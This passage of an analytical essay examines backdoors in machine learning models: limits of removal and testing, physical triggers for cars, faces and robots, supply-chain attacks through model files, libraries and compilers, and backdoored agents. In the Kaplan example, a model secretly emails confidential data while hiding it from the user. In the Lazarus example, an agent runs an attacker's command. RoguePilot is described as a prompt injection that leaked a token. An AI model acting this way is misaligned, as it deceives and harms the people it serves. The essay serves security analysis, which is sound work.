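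The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest in removing backdoors from language models, provides the most direct evidence against the strong reading. Contestants had no training data, no clean reference model and no information about the backdoors (*Tasks and Application Scenarios*). In the final phase, they had to finish within 24 hours on a single data-centre processor (*Competition Rules*). The score was the geometric mean of the model's usefulness and its resistance to the backdoor, as a percentage.

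The winning team scored 90.98 overall. Models trained on clean data from the start scored 87.45, so by this measure the repaired models were at least as good as models that never had a backdoor. Most of the winner's advantage over the organisers' baseline came from classification. The baseline did slightly better on the two text-generation tasks.

This baseline averaged the weights of several backdoored models, and the two-weight classifier shows why that can work. Suppose three copies each have a = 4, and each gives a different trigger a weight of 8. In the average, a is still 4, but each trigger's weight is only about 2.7. A triggered input with x = −1 now scores −1.3 and gets the right label. If all three copies had the same trigger, averaging would leave its weight at 8.

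But the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit* contained three backdoored models for each task, whereas a buyer usually has one. A model with a high combined score can also still carry considerable risk, since perfect usefulness and 81% resistance would give a score of 90. The organisers could calculate resistance only because they knew the triggers.

### Whether a model that passes the tests is clean

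A deployer who knows the trigger can test the repaired model directly, but a clean result cannot rule out a remaining backdoor. Suppose the deployer tries the trigger in 100 prompts, the number NIST supplied for each model in its language-model round, and the payload never appears. The trigger could still produce the payload up to about 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. The test would also miss a second backdoor with a different trigger.

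A deployer who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on a scanner, and a partial repair may make the compromise harder to detect. In one TrojAI round, four detectors ranked the language models perfectly when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Detectors in a question-answering round showed no such clear weakness. The less reliable triggers also came from the original training, not from a repair, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to repaired models.

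A repair may also suppress a backdoor without erasing it. Suppose aggressive clean training has raised a to 9 in the two-weight classifier while b is still 8. A triggered input with x = −1 scores −1, so it gets the right label and the measured attack success rate is zero. If an attacker then adds poisoned examples to a later round of training, the backdoor returns after eight steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A classifier with the same a that had never had a backdoor would give the same labels in every test, but it would take about 50 steps to compromise.

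A dormant backdoor may become active without new poisoned examples. If the attacker designed it to activate when the model is quantized, a deployer who cleans and tests the full-precision version could activate it by quantizing the model afterwards. It is therefore safest to test a model in exactly the form in which it will run. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), which proposes its own defence, notes that earlier defences against such conditional backdoors don't generalise well to ordinary ones.

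### Removal without detection

A deployer may be able to remove a backdoor that no test can find. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Two of them also worked on the 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (wrapping round at n, as a clock does at 12), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

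$$C(x,+,y) = P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The two u's cancel, so the answer is x + y if all three calls are correct, which happens in at least 55% of attempts. If the user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the result is almost certainly right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs P gets wrong.

A similar method works for a machine learning model if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input:

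1. Take the input x* that needs an answer and might contain a trigger.
2. Choose two random inputs, x and x′, that lie on a straight line with x*. The choice must be made so that each of them, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input.
3. Ask the model for its answers to x and x′, and extend the line through those answers back to x*.
4. Repeat with other pairs and take the median.

If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x* in the same direction, the estimate is

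$$y^* = \frac{r' f(x) - r f(x')}{r' - r}$$

where f is the suspect model. The model never receives x*, so a trigger in x* cannot activate anything. The attacker could have corrupted the answers to a few inputs, but a random pair will rarely include one of them.

The deployer must start with a model much more accurate than the answers they want. In the basic version of the theorem, getting an answer with an error of at most δ requires a model whose error on most ordinary inputs is at most δ/(20n), where n is the number of values in each input. If a tax model uses 100 values and the deployer wants answers within $1,000, the model must usually be right to within 50 cents. Goldwasser and colleagues improve on this bound under stronger assumptions about the errors in the data.

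A second method builds a new model. It applies to yes-or-no inputs when the correct answers depend mainly on a limited number of patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The deployer queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then estimates the weight of each one from fresh, trusted data. If the assumptions hold, the attacker's choices have essentially no influence on the new model.

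Both methods require a suspect model that is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the deployer can check with a random sample. They also make a more demanding assumption, that the true relationship between inputs and answers has a known, simple form and that the attacker cannot change it. The theorems also assume a particular distribution of inputs, such as a uniform one. Without structure of this kind, querying the suspect model has no general advantage over training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and leave open whether suitable structure is common in real data. Nobody has shown that such structure exists for open-ended tasks such as writing text or code.

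Strictly speaking, neither method repairs the delivered weights. The first contains the backdoor one answer at a time, and because it only needs queries, even an API customer could in principle use it. The second replaces the model, using unusually few resources. Still, together they show that it can be possible to get rid of a backdoor even when it is undetectable.

### What remains of the strong reading

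Deployers who have the model's weights can often weaken a backdoor a great deal, and they have a good chance of eliminating it if they know the trigger or have the poisoned examples. Most API customers cannot remove the compromise, but only because they have no access to the weights.

The evidence much better supports the claim that a deployer cannot show that the compromise has been removed. A deployer who knows the trigger can show that it now rarely works, but if the trigger is unknown, no available test of an ordinary neural network can establish that nothing is left. Herpig's sentence would fit the evidence if it said that a deployer can often change the effects of what happened in training, but usually cannot prove that the change was complete.

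## From sensors to physical action

A wrong label from a car's model can do harm only if it affects the braking, and other parts of the car can prevent that harm or make it worse.

Herpig gives the example of a simple car that recognises stop signs. A camera turns the scene into digital images, and the model determines whether each one shows a stop sign. When it finds one, the car signals the brakes to engage. Speed sensors then detect that the car is slowing, so it can adjust the braking and stop in the right place.

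### A stop sign, step by step

An attacker could poison the model's training or tamper with a part of one car. These two attacks differ at every step from sensor to physical action. Many systems resize or compress the image before the model receives it, so the table includes that step.

| Step | Backdoored model, all other parts sound | Clean model, one part tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records the sign and the trigger sticker correctly | Can leave out the sign or deliver an old image |
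| Image processing | Shrinks the image, usually with the trigger still in it | Can alter the image on its way to the model |
| Model | Labels the stop sign as a speed-limit sign | Gives the right label for whatever image it receives |
| Brake command | Gives no command to stop | Gives the right command, which tampered brakes can ignore |
| Speed feedback | Correctly reports that the car isn't slowing down | Can report a deceleration that isn't happening |

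A mechanic who tests the camera and brakes of the car with the backdoored model will find nothing wrong. The speed sensors won't reveal the fault either, because a steady speed is normal when there is no stop sign ahead.

Tampered brakes are easier to notice if the speed sensors are accurate. The car has commanded a stop, so a steady speed means that something has failed. Herpig gives the nastier example of a brake that doesn't work but still reports deceleration. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes just hard enough to stop at the line, but the brakes deliver only half the deceleration they report. The speed at the line follows from

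$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

where v₀ is the starting speed, a the deceleration and d the distance. The full deceleration would bring v² to zero. Half of it leaves v₀²/2, so the car crosses the line at about 35 km/h, and nothing in the reported figures tells it to brake harder. A separate measurement of speed, for example from satellite positioning, would reveal the discrepancy.

### From a misread image to a missed stop

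Researchers usually measure an attack's success rate per image, but a car takes many images of the same sign. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 32 metres to stop with gentle braking (3 m/s²) and about 12 metres with hard braking (8 m/s²). At that speed, it covers the 20 metres between those points in 1.4 seconds, during which a camera taking ten images per second records the sign about 14 times.

Suppose the trigger works on each image with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that the model misreads all 14 images is 0.9^14, or 23%, so a car that brakes after a single correct reading will usually stop. A car that follows the majority of the readings will almost always drive on. The independence assumption favors the defender, because images taken a tenth of a second apart look similar, and a trigger that works on one will probably work on the next.

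A sticker used as a trigger is also harder to detect from farther away. A Post-it note is about a tenth as wide as a common US stop sign, so when the sign is 30 pixels wide in the image, the note is only three pixels wide. The model may then read the sign correctly before it can detect the sticker, and a car that keeps detected signs in memory, as commercial systems commonly do, would still stop. To defeat such a car, the trigger must work from the greatest distance at which the model can read the sign.

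### Real objects as triggers

Most research on backdoors in image models adds the trigger to the image digitally, so its size, position and colours are always the same. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested wearable objects as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, taking 3,205 pictures with and without seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The attack was meant to make the model identify the wearer as a person of the attacker's choice.

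On one standard face recognition network, six of the seven objects worked in 98% to 100% of the test photographs, but the earrings worked in only 69%. Wenger and colleagues traced this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, since the network relies mostly on features near the centre. On another network the earrings worked in 85% of photographs, but the model then identified only 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, which would have exposed the attack. The tape worked in only 81% on that network, so an object that works well on one model may be less reliable on another.

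The attacker had to poison 15% to 25% of the training photographs, but the collection was small, so 25% came to only about 140 photographs. The backdoors kept working when the researchers added the kinds of image flaws that a camera's processing can introduce. However, all the photographs came from one type of phone, and the model had to distinguish only ten people.

An earlier study, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), had used real sunglasses and reading glasses, with mixed results. For two of the people tested, 40 poisoned examples were enough for the sunglasses to activate the backdoor every time. Some of the other test photographs were taken from such extreme angles that they showed little more than the side of the glasses. The attacker also needed real photographs of people wearing the glasses, as well as digitally edited ones. Wenger and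 colleagues had more success with edited images alone, and found that a person wearing the real object could activate a backdoor planted using those images.

If the trigger is something a person wears, a defender can try to identify it because the number of plausible items is limited. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that put the right object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, among its five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for simply trying out candidate objects. A security guard could then look for the items on that list.

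### Triggers on the road

Road vehicles are harder to attack than face recognition cameras because their view changes constantly. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in four models that find the edges of a traffic lane, using two traffic cones in a particular arrangement as the trigger. Cones look harmless on a road, and the researchers could not find this arrangement in common traffic datasets, so ordinary roadworks were unlikely to set off the backdoor. The attack succeeded about 96% of the time on a public dataset, with less than 3% of the training data poisoned.

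The researchers then tested the attack on two unmanned research vehicles with off-the-shelf driving software. The model mistook a right turn for a left turn, and one vehicle drove across its lane and into a roadside bush. This test is much better evidence that a backdoor can change what a vehicle does, because the stop-sign experiments had measured only a model's output. Whatever other safeguards the vehicle had didn't prevent the crash, but a production car may have more safeguards than a research vehicle.

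A backdoor triggered by traffic cones became active only when the vehicle was at a certain distance from them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, argue that earlier attacks were unreliable because they ignored changes in viewpoint, weather and light. Their trigger has no fixed shape, so various patches of mud on the road or the lens can activate it. Its average attack success rate was 25.15% higher than that of the attacks they compared it with. The drawback for the attacker is that mud is common, so the backdoor may go off by accident, perhaps while the manufacturer is still testing the car.

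A later test on real roads, reported in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), had a lower success rate. Researchers photographed two types of cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and the attack worked on 57 of 100 images. When they used software to add rain, blur or objects blocking part of the view, it still worked on 45 to 49. They had not retrained the model on images from these roads, which they think explains why the attack did worse than in their simulations. Someone who placed cones on a road would therefore have roughly an even chance of success per image. Whether that is enough depends on how the car combines its images.

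### Triggers that differ from the one in training

A real object never looks exactly the same twice, so a physical backdoor has to respond to variations of the trigger used in training. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) stud ­ied how far the trigger can change before the backdoor stops working. It examined the model's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers the model computes before choosing a label.

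In training, images with the trigger end up close together in this internal space, in a region where the attacker's label wins. Let γ be the attacker's lead at the centre of that group, meaning the difference between the score of the attacker's label and the next highest score. Let L be the most that any score can change per unit of distance. If a variant of the trigger moves an image to a distance ρ from the centre, the attacker's score can fall by at most Lρ and a rival's can rise by at most Lρ. The attacker's label therefore still wins if

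$$\rho < \frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

With a lead of 6 and L equal to 1, any variant within a distance of 3 is certain to work. A variant farther away may also work, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it. The distance depends on the model's internal numbers, so it may not match how similar two triggers look to a person.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They poisoned 1% of its training images, all with the same trigger, and then tried others:

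| Trigger in the test image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The training trigger itself | 99.5% |
| Variants designed to stay close to it internally | 97.1% |
| Random variants, keeping only those that stay close | 93.5% |
| Random variants without this selection | 75.0% |
| Variants outside the permitted range of changes | 10.1% |

The last result is close to chance. The backdoor thus responds to many triggers that were not in the training data, but not to every pattern an attacker might try. Compression, resizing, noise and changes of brightness made little difference to the selected variants.

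All of these changes were digital, with no tests of printed triggers photographed from a moving car. Still, the result helps explain why a sticker can work from several angles and fail from another. It also means that repairing a model by training it to ignore one recovered trigger may leave similar triggers working.

### When a sensor supplies the trigger

An attacker who controls the camera can add the trigger directly to the image, at the size and position that work best, whatever the distance, angle or light. Wenger and colleagues criticise research on digital triggers for assuming that the attacker can edit images while the system is running. A compromised camera makes such editing possible, though their objection is fair when the attacker is a passer-by with a sticker.

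A compromised camera could also hide the stop sign without a backdoor, but it would have to find the sign in every image and paint over it convincingly. With a backdoored model, it only has to add the same small mark to each image. If investigators later look at the recorded images, they will still see the stop sign and may blame the model or the weather before they suspect the camera.

Every camera leaves slight, distinctive traces in its images, and these may be enough to trigger a backdoor without the camera adding anything else. *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (2023) used one camera's traces as the trigger, with 21,500 photographs from various mobile phones. The model gave the attacker's answer for photographs from that camera and recognised those from other cameras correctly. A buyer who tested the model with the chosen camera would notice constant errors, so an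 attacker would have to install that camera after the acceptance tests, perhaps as a spare part.

A fault between the camera and the model can have the same effect. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), researchers used either an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in supply voltage to disturb a small processor while it copied an image. The disturbance changed one pixel, which was the trigger. In 100 test cases with simple images of handwritten digits, the model gave the attacker's label every time the fault activated the backdoor. The researchers measured separately how difficult it was to produce the right fault, which requires physical access to the device. Someone with that access could do plenty of damage without a backdoor, but with one, changing a single pixel is enough, and such a brief fault might leave no trace.

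### Robots that turn instructions into movement

Some robots use a single model, called a vision-language-action model, to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These robots may go straight from image to motion, whereas the car in Herpig's example produces a label that another program could check before the brakes engage.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted backdoors in such models and then fine-tuned them on clean data, as a buyer would. The trigger was an everyday object in the scene, such as a blue mug. In the two simulators, the tasks included putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a basket. A real robot arm had to knock over an object, cover one with a towel and put one in a box. The researchers compared their attack with an earlier one called BadVLA, and these are the averages after clean fine-tuning:

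| Setting | Attack success, new attack | Attack success, BadVLA | Tasks completed without the trigger, new attack | Tasks completed with the trigger, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator (LIBERO) | 95.3% | 31.7% | 95.0% | 3.1% |
| Second simulator (SimplerEnv) | 91.7% | 39.4% | 40.8% | 0.7% |
| Real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% | 28.3% | 5.3% |

Clean fine-tuning weakened the new attack much less than the old one. In another model tested in the first simulator, the averages were 85.9% for the new attack and 45.2% for the old one. Strong image compression didn't help much either, probably because a mug is still recognisable without fine detail. In the first simulator, compression reduced the attack success rate from 95.3% to 87.5%.

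However, "attack success" has an unusual meaning here. Zhou and colleagues calculate it from the drop in completed tasks:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{T_b}{T_c}\right) \times \frac{N_b}{N_c}$$

T is the share of tasks completed with the trigger in view, and N is the share completed without it. The subscript b stands for the backdoored model and c for a clean one, and the result is capped at 100%. When the real arm had to knock something over, the backdoored model succeeded 8% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it. The clean model succeeded 45% of the time with the trigger and 46% without it. The result is therefore (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or about 79%.

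The formula measures how well the trigger stops the robot from doing its job, so an arm that misses a bottle counts the same as an arm that hits a person. The 79.8% figure for the real arm also makes the change sound larger than it was, because the arm failed at 72% of its tasks even without the trigger. An operator might not notice a backdoor in such an unreliable robot, but would be unlikely to trust it with anything dangerous. The first simulator gives clearer evidence, because the robot there was competent until the trigger appeared.

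A robot also takes new images as it moves, which gives it chances to correct itself. Zhou and colleagues mention this as one reason older backdoor methods work poorly on robots. In one of their comparisons, fine-tuning on clean data brought the arm's path closer to normal but left a noticeable deviation. They tested only fixed triggers and fixed harmful behaviours, and their physical tests used only one type of arm, at a table. The attacker also had full control of the model before its release, so the results don't show that someone could do the same by publishing poisoned data.

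### Redundancy and its limits

Herpig's point that redundant safety features make complete failure unlikely is persuasive when the parts fail independently. If two channels each miss one stop sign in 1,000, both miss the same sign only once in a million:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses}) \times P(B\text{ misses} \mid A\text{ misses}) = 0.001 \times 0.001$$

The second factor is the chance that channel B misses a sign that channel A has missed. It equals 0.001 only if the two channels fail independently.

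Now suppose the channels are two cameras whose images go to copies of the same backdoored model, and that a trigger works 90% of the time for each. Both cameras then miss the sign in 80% to 90% of triggered cases. The rate may be below 90% because the cameras have slightly different views, so the trigger might work for only one of them. It can't be below 80% because each camera gets the sign right in 10% of cases, so at least one gets it right in at most 20%. The second camera therefore adds little protection against the backdoor, even though it protects well against a fault such as a cracked lens.

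A channel that doesn't use the model helps far more. If the car also has a map of stop signs that is right 99% of the time, and it stops whenever the camera or the map indicates a sign, it fails in only 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, of triggered cases. This assumes that errors in the map are independent of the trigger. An attacker who can choose the place will look for a sign that the map doesn't contain, perhaps one that went up last week, and the failure rate there is again 90%. The map is also less independent of the model if its maker updates it using the same model's readings of signs.

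The benefit depends on how the car combines its channels. Suppose the manufacturer makes the car stop only if the camera and the map agree, to avoid needless braking. The car then stops in 9.9% of triggered cases (0.1 × 0.99), slightly worse than with no map. Requiring agreement works better against a backdoor that makes the model report stop signs that don't exist. If the map wrongly shows a sign at 1% of the places where this happens, the car stops falsely in 0.9% of triggered cases, while stopping when either channel reports a sign would cause false stops in at least 90%.

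A majority vote among three channels is a common compromise. If the channels are one backdoored camera, the map, and a third independent source that is also right 99% of the time, the car would miss the sign in about 1.8% of triggered cases. If the third source is another camera running the same model, the two cameras can outvote the map, and the car fails in 80% to 90% of triggered cases.

Backup hardware that carries out a decision doesn't correct a wrong one. Cars commonly have two brake circuits in case one leaks, but neither engages without a command. Other sensors help only if they measure something relevant. Radar can't read a stop sign, but it can detect a lorry crossing the junction and may still trigger emergency braking, so Herpig is right that a missed sign need not cause a collision. However, the car then depends on its last safeguard more often than its designers intended, which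 fits his warning that attacks on single parts lower robustness.

Identical parts can fail together even without an attacker. Herpig refers to Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice crystals disrupted its airspeed measurements. The aircraft had several airspeed probes, but they were exposed to the same ice. A manufacturer with several safety channels should therefore check what they have in common, including how their models were trained. Channels from different suppliers may still contain models derived from the same public one. The manufacturer may not know this, because Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and pre-trained models it relies on.

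### One model in every car

Someone who tampers with brakes or cameras has to do it car by car. Herpig points out that an attacker who changes the training images, the classifier or a pre-trained model can create a weakness in every car that uses the resulting system.

The average number of errors is a poor measure of this difference. Suppose 2,000 cars pass a junction each day, and each normally misses one stop sign in 1,000. About two will drive through, and it is hard to predict which. If someone puts a trigger sticker on the sign and the backdoor works on 90% of the cars, about 1,800 will drive through. The chance that ten cars in a row miss the sign is normally 10^−30, if they fail independently. With the sticker, it is at least 0.9^10, or 35%, if every car has the same 90% chance of missing the sign.

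Ordinary defects tend to appear in some cars before others, which gives the manufacturer time to notice a pattern and recall the rest. A backdoor may cause no errors in millions of kilometres of driving and then affect every car that encounters the trigger. A long safety record is evidence of safety only in the conditions in which the cars have driven, and those may never have included the trigger. The same can happen with an accidental weakness in a clean model, since every copy of the model has it.

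A sticker affects only the cars that pass it, so an attacker who wants to disrupt a whole country needs many stickers or a way to place the trigger inside the cars, perhaps through a tampered software update for the cameras. A common trigger such as mud would also reach many cars at once, but the attacker couldn't control when that happened.

Using the same model in every car makes repair simpler, because the manufacturer can replace it everywhere with a single update if the cars can receive updates. But the manufacturer needs a replacement it has good reason to trust, and until it has one, it may have to switch off the model's function in the whole fleet.

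## How a compromised model affects connected IT systems

Herpig's warning applies to computer networks as well as brakes and cameras. A compromised model can harm a network through malicious code or through its own behaviour. The code may be in the model's files or in a library (ready-made software that other programs use), and it runs on the computer that loads the file or library. The model's behaviour is stored in its weights and has an effect only when a person or another program acts on the model's output.

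### Malicious code in model files and libraries

Some common model file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, along with the model's numbers. The loading program carries out these instructions, so an attacker can add some that copy files or connect to an outside server. The added instructions run before the model makes any predictions, with all the permissions of the user who loaded it. Other formats store only data, which prevents this attack.

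Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, a public repository. The count doesn't show how many people loaded one of these models or lost anything as a result. In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two more models on Hugging Face whose files opened a connection to an outside computer. The repository's scanner had missed them because the files were packed in an unusual way. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the technique than a real campaign.

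Libraries give an attacker more reach, because thousands of projects can use the same one. PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for training neural networks, issues nightly builds, which are test versions with the latest changes. PyTorch (2022) warned that anyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December 2022 had also installed a malicious program. The builds needed a package named torchtriton, and the installer fetched a malicious package that someone had put on the public Python index under the same name. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

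According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the program collected files and system information and sent them out in encrypted requests of the kind computers use to look up internet addresses. The person who made the copy denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. The theft is well documented, but it is unclear whether anyone misused the data. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the build process of Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images, and published versions that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

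Malicious code can also exploit fine-tuning, the further training that many organisations do on their own machines to keep confidential records private. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that tampered code supplied with a model can steal secrets from those records, including the keys that give programs access to other services. Earlier attacks that altered only the model's weights were poor at capturing such keys, which are rare in the data and look random.

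### Why security tools find code but not behaviour

PyTorch users only had to uninstall the nightly build and torchtriton, then install a newer build. This works because the malicious program is separate from the software that people want. A scanner can compare files with known malicious programs, or flag a model file that contains instructions for opening a network connection. If the scanner misses something, as Hugging Face's did, an analyst can still take the program apart to see what it does, and the scanner's makers can then update it.

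A backdoor in a model's weights consists of numbers, with no instruction to send a file or open a connection. In the two-weight classifier, it is the number 8, which would be harmless in many other models. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that poisoned training examples may leave no obvious traces in the finished model. A poisoned model is also harder to replace than a library, because a clean version of a library usually exists already, while a clean version of the model may require new training on data that someone has checked.

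Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that an expert can work out everything a conventional program does from its compiled form, but can predict almost nothing about a model's behaviour from its weights. A reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, objects that this is the wrong test, and that what matters is a verifiable record of where a model came from, training that others can repeat, and a way to tell whether anyone has altered the file.

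The two positions are closer than the reply's title suggests, because Semgrep also calls for records of origin and independent audits. After an incident, records of origin would help investigators identify models that share a source. But an accurate record of a training run doesn't rule out poisoning unless someone also checks the data. Semgrep is right that no tool finds these backdoors reliably, though specialised scanners such as Microsoft's find some.

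### Compilers and training libraries

Before a model can run efficiently on a particular chip, a program called a compiler usually translates it into instructions for that chip. In 2022, Clifford and colleagues described ImpNet, a backdoor that a tampered compiler adds during this translation. Ross Anderson, who worked on the attack, explains that the compiler recognises what kind of model it is translating, such as one for images or text, and adds a trigger suited to that kind (quoted in Schneier, 2022, *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*).

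The two-weight classifier shows why earlier checks can miss this. Suppose a clean version has a = 4 and b = 0. The tampered compiler reads those weights and produces a program that computes

$$s = 4x + 0\cdot t + 8t$$

This program gives every input the same score as the backdoored version does, but the 8 appears nowhere in the training data or the weights, so the deployer couldn't find it by inspecting them. Retraining wouldn't remove it, because the compiler would add the same term to the new model.

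Clifford and colleagues conclude that some backdoors of this type can be detected reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts them, and that removing them at any other stage is a significant challenge. If the deployer knows that the compiler is at fault, they can fix the model by compiling the clean weights again with a trustworthy compiler, but it is hard to know which compiler to trust. Semgrep cites the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who in 1984 described a compiler that secretly inserted a backdoor into the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed the backdoor.

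A related technique, ShadowLogic, puts the backdoor in a model's computational graph, which specifies the operations to perform and their order. The graph is often distributed in the same file as the weights. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) mentions research in which such a backdoor silently changed an agent's requests to other software.

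An attacker could also alter a library so that it weakens the models people train with it. The library handles every training example and usually supplies the random numbers. An altered version could add poisoned examples in the computer's memory while the files on disk stay clean, or replace the random numbers with ones the attacker chose, as in the undetectable backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. Anderson lists the order of the training data among the things to verify.

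This kind of attack uses an altered software library to introduce a flaw into the weights of models trained with it. Once someone notices the alteration, an administrator can replace the library in minutes, but every model already trained with it keeps the flaw. To find these models, the developer would need to know which version of the library was used to train each one. In the PyTorch and Ultralytics cases, the reported harm was stolen data and computing power, not weaker models.

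### How text becomes action

A language model produces only text, and the software around it determines what the text can do. In a simple chat program, it appears on a screen. An agent's software also looks for requests to use a tool:

1. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or an email account.
2. The model writes a request that names a tool and what to do with it.
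3. The software checks that the request has the right format and that the agent has permission to use the tool.
4. It runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request.

These steps don't check whether the user wanted the action. A payload therefore succeeds if it has the right format and falls within the agent's permissions, which are often those of the employee who started the agent.

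A compromised model affects connected systems fastest through the commands it issues. Microsoft researchers showed this with Lazarus, a technique for planting a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without training. They changed neurons that are almost never active so that they would respond to a trigger by forcing the model to write the attacker's command. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on a model with eight billion parameters, in which the researcher edited ten neurons and gave the agent a faulty web server to repair. The agent worked normally for three turns. A routine connection error then triggered the backdoor, and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside program.

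*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a similar result, in which the same kind of payload came from poisoned web text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Sending messages requires fewer permissions than running commands but can still do serious damage. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model on about 200 synthetic examples, half of them ordinary conversations, to act as an assistant at a drug company. The trigger was confidential research data, so an employee could activate the backdoor by asking for help with a report that contained it. The model then called its email tool to send the data to an address nobody had typed, and gave the employee a useful answer that didn't mention the email. The tool was a dummy,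 so no message left the machine. Kaplan reports no success rate and warns that the model is weak, with only half a billion parameters.

Kaplan contrasts this with a common rule of thumb that an agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. He argues that a backdoored model with one outgoing channel is enough. His own example still needs private data to steal, so it removes only the condition that the agent reads untrusted text. This matters because a company might otherwise feel safe if its agent reads only internal documents.

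(Untrusted text can make a clean model do similar things. In the RoguePilot attack, hidden instructions in a GitHub issue, a kind of public task description, could make GitHub's coding assistant leak an access token. Nobody had tampered with the model, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. An investigator who sees an agent leak a token therefore can't conclude that its model has a backdoor.)

### Paxton-Fear's experiment

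If a model writes code for other programs, its effects may appear much later and on a different computer. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, tested how hard it is to make a model write unsafe code. The French news report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* translates parts of her July 2026 post about the experiment.

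She first made a harmless change, fine-tuning an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to use a different naming style in JavaScript. The model used the new style even when she explicitly asked for the old one. She then trained it to write vulnerable code, and ten poisoned examples were enough to make its code reliably open to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine running the code. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* puts the cost at under $100 and the time at about an hour. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

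Paxton-Fear's ten examples are not directly comparable to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, because the tasks were different. She controlled the fine-tuning, so she could decide how often the model saw each example and how much clean data it saw. Neither news report describes a trigger. If the model always wrote vulnerable code, it had no backdoor in the strict sense, and a buyer could find the flaw by having a few samples of its code reviewed.

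The published accounts also omit the model's name and the attack's success rate. They mention no test of whether a human reviewer or an automated code scanner would have caught the unsafe code, or whether the flaw would have survived further training by someone else. The experiment didn't test whether an attacker could persuade a company to install the altered model. It shows that the training step is cheap, but not how often an attack would succeed from start to finish.

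AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a more selective attack. The researcher altered five open-weight models so that they inserted malicious code only when they worked on one software project. A reviewer who tried one of these models on any other project would see normal code. The models recognised the project from many small clues, so there was no fixed string to search for. AISLE notes that such triggers are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong clue.

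### When one model's output is another model's input

Companies increasingly connect models in a chain, so one compromised model can affect others that nobody has tampered with. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a phishing filter that could be the first model in such a chain. The filter confidently classified every email from one domain as safe, however malicious the message was. Making a backdoor of this type reliable took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

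Suppose a company puts such a filter in front of an assistant that reads invoices and proposes payments, and a clerk approves or rejects each proposal. The assistant is clean. An attacker sends fake invoices from the domain that the filter trusts, and a payment goes out only if all three let it through:

$$P(\text{payment}) = P(\text{filter passes}) \times P(\text{assistant proposes} \mid \text{passed}) \times P(\text{clerk approves} \mid \text{proposed})$$

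These are the results for some invented but plausible values:

| Arrangement | Filter passes | Assistant proposes payment | Clerk approves | Payments per 1,000 fake invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean filter | 2% | 30% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Backdoored filter | 95% | 30% | 20% | 57 |
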